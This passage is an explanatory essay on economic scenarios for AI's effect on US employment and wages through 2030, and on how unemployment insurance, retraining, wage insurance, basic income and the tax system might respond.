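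The model divides workers into two groups. The first group has cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which account for about 62 percent of US employment. The second includes construction workers, drivers and cooks. AI affects only the first group's tasks. As it takes over those tasks, some people have to move to the second group, and unemployment rises while they look for work.

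Korinek and colleagues chose these main inputs for the start of 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, as a share of all work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion: how much of that work people do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (logarithmic) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share of AI use | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
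| Ease of changing occupation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

A gain of 0.30 means about 35 percent more output for the same cost, and a gain of 0.80 more than doubles it. The last row shows how effective it is to search for a job in the other group, relative to searching in one's own. The estimate for normal times is 0.17, or 17 percent as effective. The lower values reflect a guess that switching groups gets harder when many displaced people try it at once.

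The results below compare each scenario with a no-AI path, in which unemployment is 3.8 percent and GDP grows 2 percent a year.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
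| Labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to the no-AI path | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, relative to the no-AI path | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

A short calculation reproduces the productivity gains behind these figures. In the modest scenario, AI can affect 20 percent of work and people use it for 20 percent of that, or 4 percent of all work. Multiplying this by the 30 percent gain per task and labor's 60 percent share of income (0.04 × 0.30 × 0.60) gives about 0.7 percent more TFP. That is close to Acemoglu's ten-year estimate, but here the gain arrives by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work and the gain per task is 80 percent, so TFP rises by about 14 percent (0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60). The full model gives 13.4 percent, because the shortcut is less accurate for large changes. GDP rises by much more than TFP in the extreme scenario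 because investment makes the capital stock 56 percent larger.

Only the model's extreme scenario reaches the 10 to 20 percent unemployment that Amodei warned of, near the bottom of his range. In that scenario, nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones, according to a September 2026 NPR report carried by Michigan Public. The model doesn't distinguish beginners from experienced staff, so it can't be used to test his claim about entry-level jobs.

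In the substantial scenario, by contrast, growth is faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labor share falls almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment still rises by less than one percentage point. AI can therefore have a large effect on the economy without putting many people out of work.

### What the extreme scenario requires

AGI would produce the extreme scenario only if people also used it widely. If AI could do all cognitive work but people used it for only a fifth of that work, it would do about 12 percent of all tasks, the same as in the substantial scenario. With that scenario's other inputs, unemployment would stay below 5 percent. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, expects capabilities to improve very fast and use to spread more slowly.

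The extreme scenario doesn't need full AGI either. In it, AI could do about 80 percent of cognitive work and actually does about half. That would take a steep rise, since Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of all work and people used it for a tenth of that. That share would have to rise sixfold by the start of 2030, which is roughly the pace at which American firms were adopting AI in the year to September 2025, before growth seemed to slow.

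The assumption that AI creates no new tasks for people matters just as much. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27 percent of all the work people do. If one new task appeared for every two that AI automated, the net loss would be half as large. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, and were about half as numerous from 1987 to 2017. Creating no new tasks would be a sharp break with that record. Amodei's argument that AI will compete for the new cognitive jobs too is a reason to expect such a break, but the historical evidence so far favors Autor's side.

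The scenario also depends on an investment boom that raises the capital stock 56 percent above normal by 2030. Korinek and colleagues put the normal stock at about three and a half years of GDP, so the extra capital would come to roughly $65 trillion. Building most of that in three and a half years would take more than half of today's US GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. They assume the supply of capital is fairly responsive because data centers take only a year or two to build and can draw on money from around the world. Even so, the investment boom looks like one of the least plausible parts of the scenario.

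Slower investment would be worse for workers. When Korinek and colleagues make the supply of capital a third as responsive, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent below that path instead of almost 10 percent above it. Wages fall because automation outpaces capital accumulation, the same mechanism Korinek and Suh describe.

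Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that growth will be anywhere near this fast. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, lists five conditions that Moll thinks would all have to be met. AI would have to spread much faster than earlier technologies and start improving itself through automated research. People would have to keep buying what AI makes cheap, total demand would have to absorb the extra output, and trust and investment would have to escape disruption by a major AI-related cyber incident. Moll suspects that people in the industry extrapolate from their own part of the economy. In August 2026 he bet $40,000 on his view, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He loses if US GDP per person grows by 15 percent within a single year by the end of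 2033, which is about the growth rate in the extreme scenario.

Moll may well be right about growth, but workers can lose income even when AI raises GDP only modestly. Korinek and colleagues modeled a case that combines the AI of their substantial scenario with the disruption of their extreme one, in which AI mostly automates work, no new tasks appear, and changing jobs is very difficult. They also assumed that capital would be slow to arrive. GDP was only 7 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while total labor income was about 7 percent lower, a loss equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

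Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces. The worker's whole wage then goes to the machine's owner, but the economy gains little extra output to raise demand for other workers. A mediocre AI system that employers adopt widely could therefore hurt wages more than an excellent one.

### Unemployment or lower pay

How much unemployment AI causes also depends on how fast wages adjust. When demand for cognitive work falls, employers can lower wages or lay people off. In the main results, wages for cognitive work move halfway each year toward the level at which everyone would have a job.

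In the extreme scenario, the same AI abilities and use lead to different outcomes depending on how quickly wages adjust. If wages are fully flexible, unemployment is 3.1 percent, lower than it would be without AI. Cognitive employment barely falls, but cognitive wages drop to 42 percent below the no-AI path. If pay closes only a tenth of the gap each year, cognitive wages end up about 3 percent above that path, but unemployment reaches 15.2 percent overall and 24 percent among cognitive workers.

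The evidence on how readily real wages fall is mixed. Employers usually reset base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests that wages would adjust slowly and more workers would be laid off. But displaced workers who find new jobs typically earn 10 to 20 percent less, and those who change occupation lose the most. Korinek and colleagues chose a middle value for how quickly wages adjust, reasoning that pay falls faster in a large and visible shock, as it did in 2009 and 2020. Because pay cuts can take the place of layoffs, the unemployment rate is an incomplete test of Amodei's warning. It could stay near 4 percent while office workers lose a large part of their pay.

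Workers outside the cognitive occupations do well in all of these cases because their labor becomes the scarce input. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where faster design and permitting would lead to more projects and more demand for builders. But the model leaves out advances in robotics, so builders face no competition from robots. In Korinek's own scarcity argument, robots follow soon after AGI, which would take away the main alternative work for displaced office workers. Largely for this reason, he and his colleagues end their analysis at 2030.

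Their model also omits falls in demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead other firms to lay off staff, and this could push unemployment above the figures in the table. It also leaves out financial shocks, ordinary recessions and catastrophic risks. Other omitted factors could lower unemployment, including government help for displaced workers and the extra demand from building data centers. Some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

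Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the three scenarios, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and entered the answers into the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6 percent in 2030.

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Low unemployment today is therefore consistent with any of them. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing, according to *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. A recession or another unrelated shock in that period could make the early signs hard to read.

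## Could unemployment insurance, retraining and the tax system cope?

People who disagree about how AI will affect jobs can still agree that governments should prepare. In July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab released a four-sentence open letter urging institutions to act now. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Acemoglu and some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, as Nolan reported. The signers wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could displace workers on a large scale.

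The letter's wording allows people to sign for different reasons. Someone who shares Amodei's fears can sign because of the job losses. Acemoglu, who expects small productivity gains, has long wanted to steer AI toward complementing people, as the last part of the letter asks. The letter names no program or tax, and there is much less agreement on those.

### What unemployment insurance covers

US unemployment insurance dates from the 1930s. Employers pay for it through a payroll tax, and each state sets its own benefits within federal rules. To qualify, people must have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over roughly the previous year, and be looking for work. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from the Washington research center Equitable Growth. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina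 stop at 12 weeks. Nationally, the average benefit is about a third of the average wage, but in some states, including Florida and Arizona, it is less than 15 percent.

Only about a quarter of unemployed Americans receive unemployment insurance. That share is close to a record low, partly because several states have cut the number of weeks of benefits, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 government finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied, and blames confusing rules and a complicated application.

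Unemployment insurance is best suited to mass layoffs, since it exists for people who lose jobs. But a Florida worker can collect at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300 in total. The weekly benefit would replace 18 percent of pay for an office worker who earned $1,500 a week, and it would run out long before a one-year retraining course ended. A federal-state program from 1970 adds 13 to 20 weeks where unemployment is high, but the triggers that activate it work so badly that Congress has passed temporary expansions nine times.

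During the pandemic, Congress opened unemployment benefits to gig workers and the self-employed, and the share of unemployed people receiving them rose to as much as 88 percent, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. The share was 90 percent in California but 25 percent in Florida. Anthropic (2026) notes in its policy framework that many states ran the program on outdated computer systems, took months to put emergency extensions in place and made billions of dollars in improper payments. It also cites research finding that longer benefits during the pandemic and after the 2008 crisis did little to discourage people from looking for work.

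Longer benefits help most when the old jobs are coming back. After the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, many recipients used up even their extended benefits before they found work. If AI permanently reduces the demand for office work, many people with similar skills will be searching at the same time, and an extra 20 weeks of benefits would only delay when their support runs out.

If hiring of beginners collapsed, unemployment insurance would help few of the people affected. A graduate who has never held a job has no earnings record and hasn't lost a job. About 1.2 million Americans completed a bachelor's degree in 2024, and most new graduates can't claim benefits. One proposed remedy is a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people who are looking for work but don't qualify for unemployment insurance.

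Anthropic proposes something similar, a monthly payment that would also cover new entrants who have searched for some time without finding work. But the payment is part of a package meant for when unemployment reaches about 10 percent. The missing jobs for young people in the ADP payroll data would add only about one percentage point to the unemployment rate, so new entrants could do very badly without triggering the payment. Anthropic also recommends watching other signals, including labor force participation and wages, but a trigger based on the employment of people in their early twenties would fit this problem better.

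Falling pay is even harder to insure against. States pay partial benefits to some workers whose hours are cut, but nothing to someone who works full time for a lower salary. In the version of Anthropic's extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, office workers lose much of their pay but unemployment does not rise, so unemployment insurance would pay out almost nothing extra.

Denmark's system would cope better with the first two of these problems. It replaces up to 90 percent of previous pay for up to two years, though a cap makes the share much lower for well-paid workers. New graduates can join an insurance fund and draw a reduced benefit. Denmark also spends well over 1 percent of GDP on helping unemployed people train and find work, compared with about 0.1 percent in the United States.

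Most Danish unemployment insurance funds have ties to unions. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes a related arrangement for the United States, in which unions would run unemployment benefits and retraining. Hertel-Fernandez hopes this would also help unions recruit, though their low membership means they would have to build much of the capacity to run these programs from scratch.

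### Retraining and wage insurance

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute summarized, economists supported retraining more than any other policy they were asked about, and 71.8 percent backed a program for unemployed people leaving jobs at high risk of automation. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the program to raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point, or about 2.76 million people, and annual GDP growth by 0.2 points. They gave the program only a 10 percent chance of being enacted.

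One percentage point would be a lot for a training program to achieve, and the record is mixed. A large randomized evaluation of federal programs for adults and displaced workers found that intensive help from counselors raised earnings modestly, but that adding money for training brought no clear further gain within 30 months. Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that train people for particular employers or industries and found much larger earnings gains, of about 12 to 34 percent after training. Those programs screened applicants and served mostly low-wage workers, who moved into better-paid fields. A laid-off financial analyst may have no better-paid field to move into, particularly if AI is also improving at all of the related jobs.

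The closest precedent for helping workers displaced by a particular economic change is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost jobs to imports. It paid for training and provided longer income support. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications went, more or less at random, to lenient or strict government investigators. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained but were about $50,000 ahead overall after ten years. By then they no longer earned more each year, which suggests that their new skills had lost value over time, and AI could make that happen sooner.

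According to *Lessons from past policies to support displaced workers in era of AI*, the program never reached many of the workers it was meant for. Congress let its authorization lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers. Its design also made it slow, because officials first had to establish that trade had caused the layoffs.

A program for AI-displaced workers would face a worse version of that problem. Imports show up in customs data, whereas a firm that adopts AI, loses a client and lays off ten people may not know itself which of them AI replaced. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case for strengthening general unemployment insurance instead, so that nobody has to prove why a job disappeared. Mary Beech reaches a similar view in the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* and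 adds that a separate program would depend on Congress to keep renewing it, which is how Trade Adjustment Assistance ended. This seems right to me as a matter of administration—

general benefits are simpler to run, and they also reach people who lose work because an AI-using competitor took their employer's customers.

The evidence for wage insurance is stronger, and comes from a small part of the same trade program. Workers aged 50 or over who took a new job at lower pay could receive half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive used census records to compare workers just above and just below the age cutoff. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years, and they earned about $18,000 more over four years, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The government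 recovered its costs because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. Anthropic, which recommends wage insurance even when unemployment is normal, acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

These results come from older workers, many of them from manufacturing, in an economy that still had jobs. Wage insurance pays people to accept a new job quickly, so it does little when there are too few jobs. The $50,000 limit would also exclude many displaced office workers, and raising it would make the program more expensive. Workers whose pay falls while they stay in the same job would get nothing.

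In 2001, Robert Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, for two years from the date of the job loss. The two years would include time spent looking for work, which would reward people for finding a job early. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan now proposes insurance against disruption from AI and estimates its cost.

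Private funders have acted faster than Congress, but on a much smaller scale. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, has more than $500 million for training and job programs, starting in four states. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. The low end of Amodei's unemployment forecast implies about ten million more people out of work. The fund would have about $50 for each of them, so it makes more sense as a way to find out which programs work.

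### Income without a job, or a job for everyone

If too few jobs remain, neither retraining nor wage insurance can replace the lost income. Amodei has called for income support as well as wage insurance, and in May 2025 he suggested that the government collect a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from their models and redistribute it. Anthropic's framework for unemployment above historical peaks goes further. It would make benefits last longer and gradually move them toward the same amount for everyone, because paying people according to a salary they earned years ago becomes hard to justify. The company lists a universal basic income and public funds with stakes in AI as options, but does not yet endorse either.

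Korinek has suggested introducing a very small basic income early and raising it as labor income declines. The government would then have a working payment system before it needed one. It also would not have to decide in advance which forecast is right, because the payment could stay small if AI's effects turned out to be modest.

Economists are divided on basic income. In the Karger survey, 37.4 percent supported it and 38.2 percent opposed it, and respondents expected it to lower labor force participation by two percentage points. An experiment that Altman helped fund found a similar effect. It gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and their participation fell by about two points relative to a control group. Such a decline is a real drawback while employers need workers, but it matters much less in an economy where AI does most of the work, which is the situation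 the payment is meant for.

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects to making basic income the goal. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, published in *Democracy*, he argues that a society should first decide what it wants its economy to do for people. His answer is economic dignity, which in his earlier work includes being able to care for a family and pursue one's potential. A monthly payment provides only part of that, so he favors full employment.

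Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, would tax AI to pay for public jobs in care, teaching and infrastructure, modeled on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s. In the Karger survey, 13.7 percent of economists supported a job guarantee, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. The merit of such a program depends largely on whether the jobs produce something people need. The United States is short of care workers, so hiring more would be useful however AI develops. If robots could eventually provide care equally well, the case for hiring people would rest on the preference for human carers and on the value of work to those who do it.

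Solon and Gramm doubt that government should do more. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they argue that these safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. The training evaluations partly support this argument, but the evidence on wage insurance contradicts it, since wage insurance brought people back to work sooner.

### Who would pay

The federal government raises about half of its revenue from individual income taxes, which fall mostly on wages, and another third from payroll taxes. Korinek and Lockwood argued in 2025 that this makes public finances vulnerable to AI. Labor bears higher effective tax rates than capital, so when income shifts from wages to profits, the government collects a smaller share of it while more people need support. Casar points out that payroll taxes also give employers a reason to automate, because a firm no longer pays the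 tax on a worker it replaces with software.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely more on consumption taxes at first. These apply to spending whether the money came from wages or profits, and they discourage investment less than a tax on capital does. If AI systems later used most of the economy's output to expand themselves, human consumption would become too narrow a tax base, and governments would have to tax capital more directly. In the Karger survey, 45.9 percent of economists opposed one such tax, on computing power.

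Faster growth would help, though perhaps less than it appears. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR that growth could bring a tax windfall large enough to help displaced workers on a scale "unimaginable today," Nolan reported. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated that if AI added half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and everyone's income rose in proportion, federal debt would reach about 136 percent of GDP after 30 years instead of 175 percent.

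But 30 of those 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. After people retire, for example, Social Security raises their benefits in line with prices, not wages. If Congress let retirees and public services share in the growth, as it broadly has in the past, much of the improvement would disappear. Dynan and colleagues also assume here that wages rise along with profits, which is the easiest case for the tax system.

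Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, points out that labor income need not fall when labor's share does, because a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth just as much. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, if GDP without AI is 100, workers receive about 60. With AI, GDP is 132 and the labor share is 45.2 percent, so workers again receive about 60. The total wage base for taxes would also be about the same.

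However, the total does not show the large shift in income between workers. Pay from cognitive jobs falls by 31 percent, because wages drop and fewer people hold those jobs, while construction workers, drivers and others earn much more. Korinek and colleagues calculate that compensating cognitive workers would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP. That is roughly what the United States now spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, and more than half of what the federal government collects in taxes.

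In principle, the economy could afford the transfer. Income from capital would rise from about 40 to 72 on the same scale, and the transfer would cost about 12, a little over a third of the increase, before allowing for the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. At a rate of 3 percent, Amodei's token tax could not raise that much unless AI companies' revenue were three times the size of the whole economy.

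Spreading the money evenly would not compensate the people who lost it either. Nine percent of today's GDP would give every adult about $900 a month. An electrician whose wages had risen by a third would receive this on top of the raise, while an analyst who had lost a $90,000-a-year job would recover only about an eighth of that salary.
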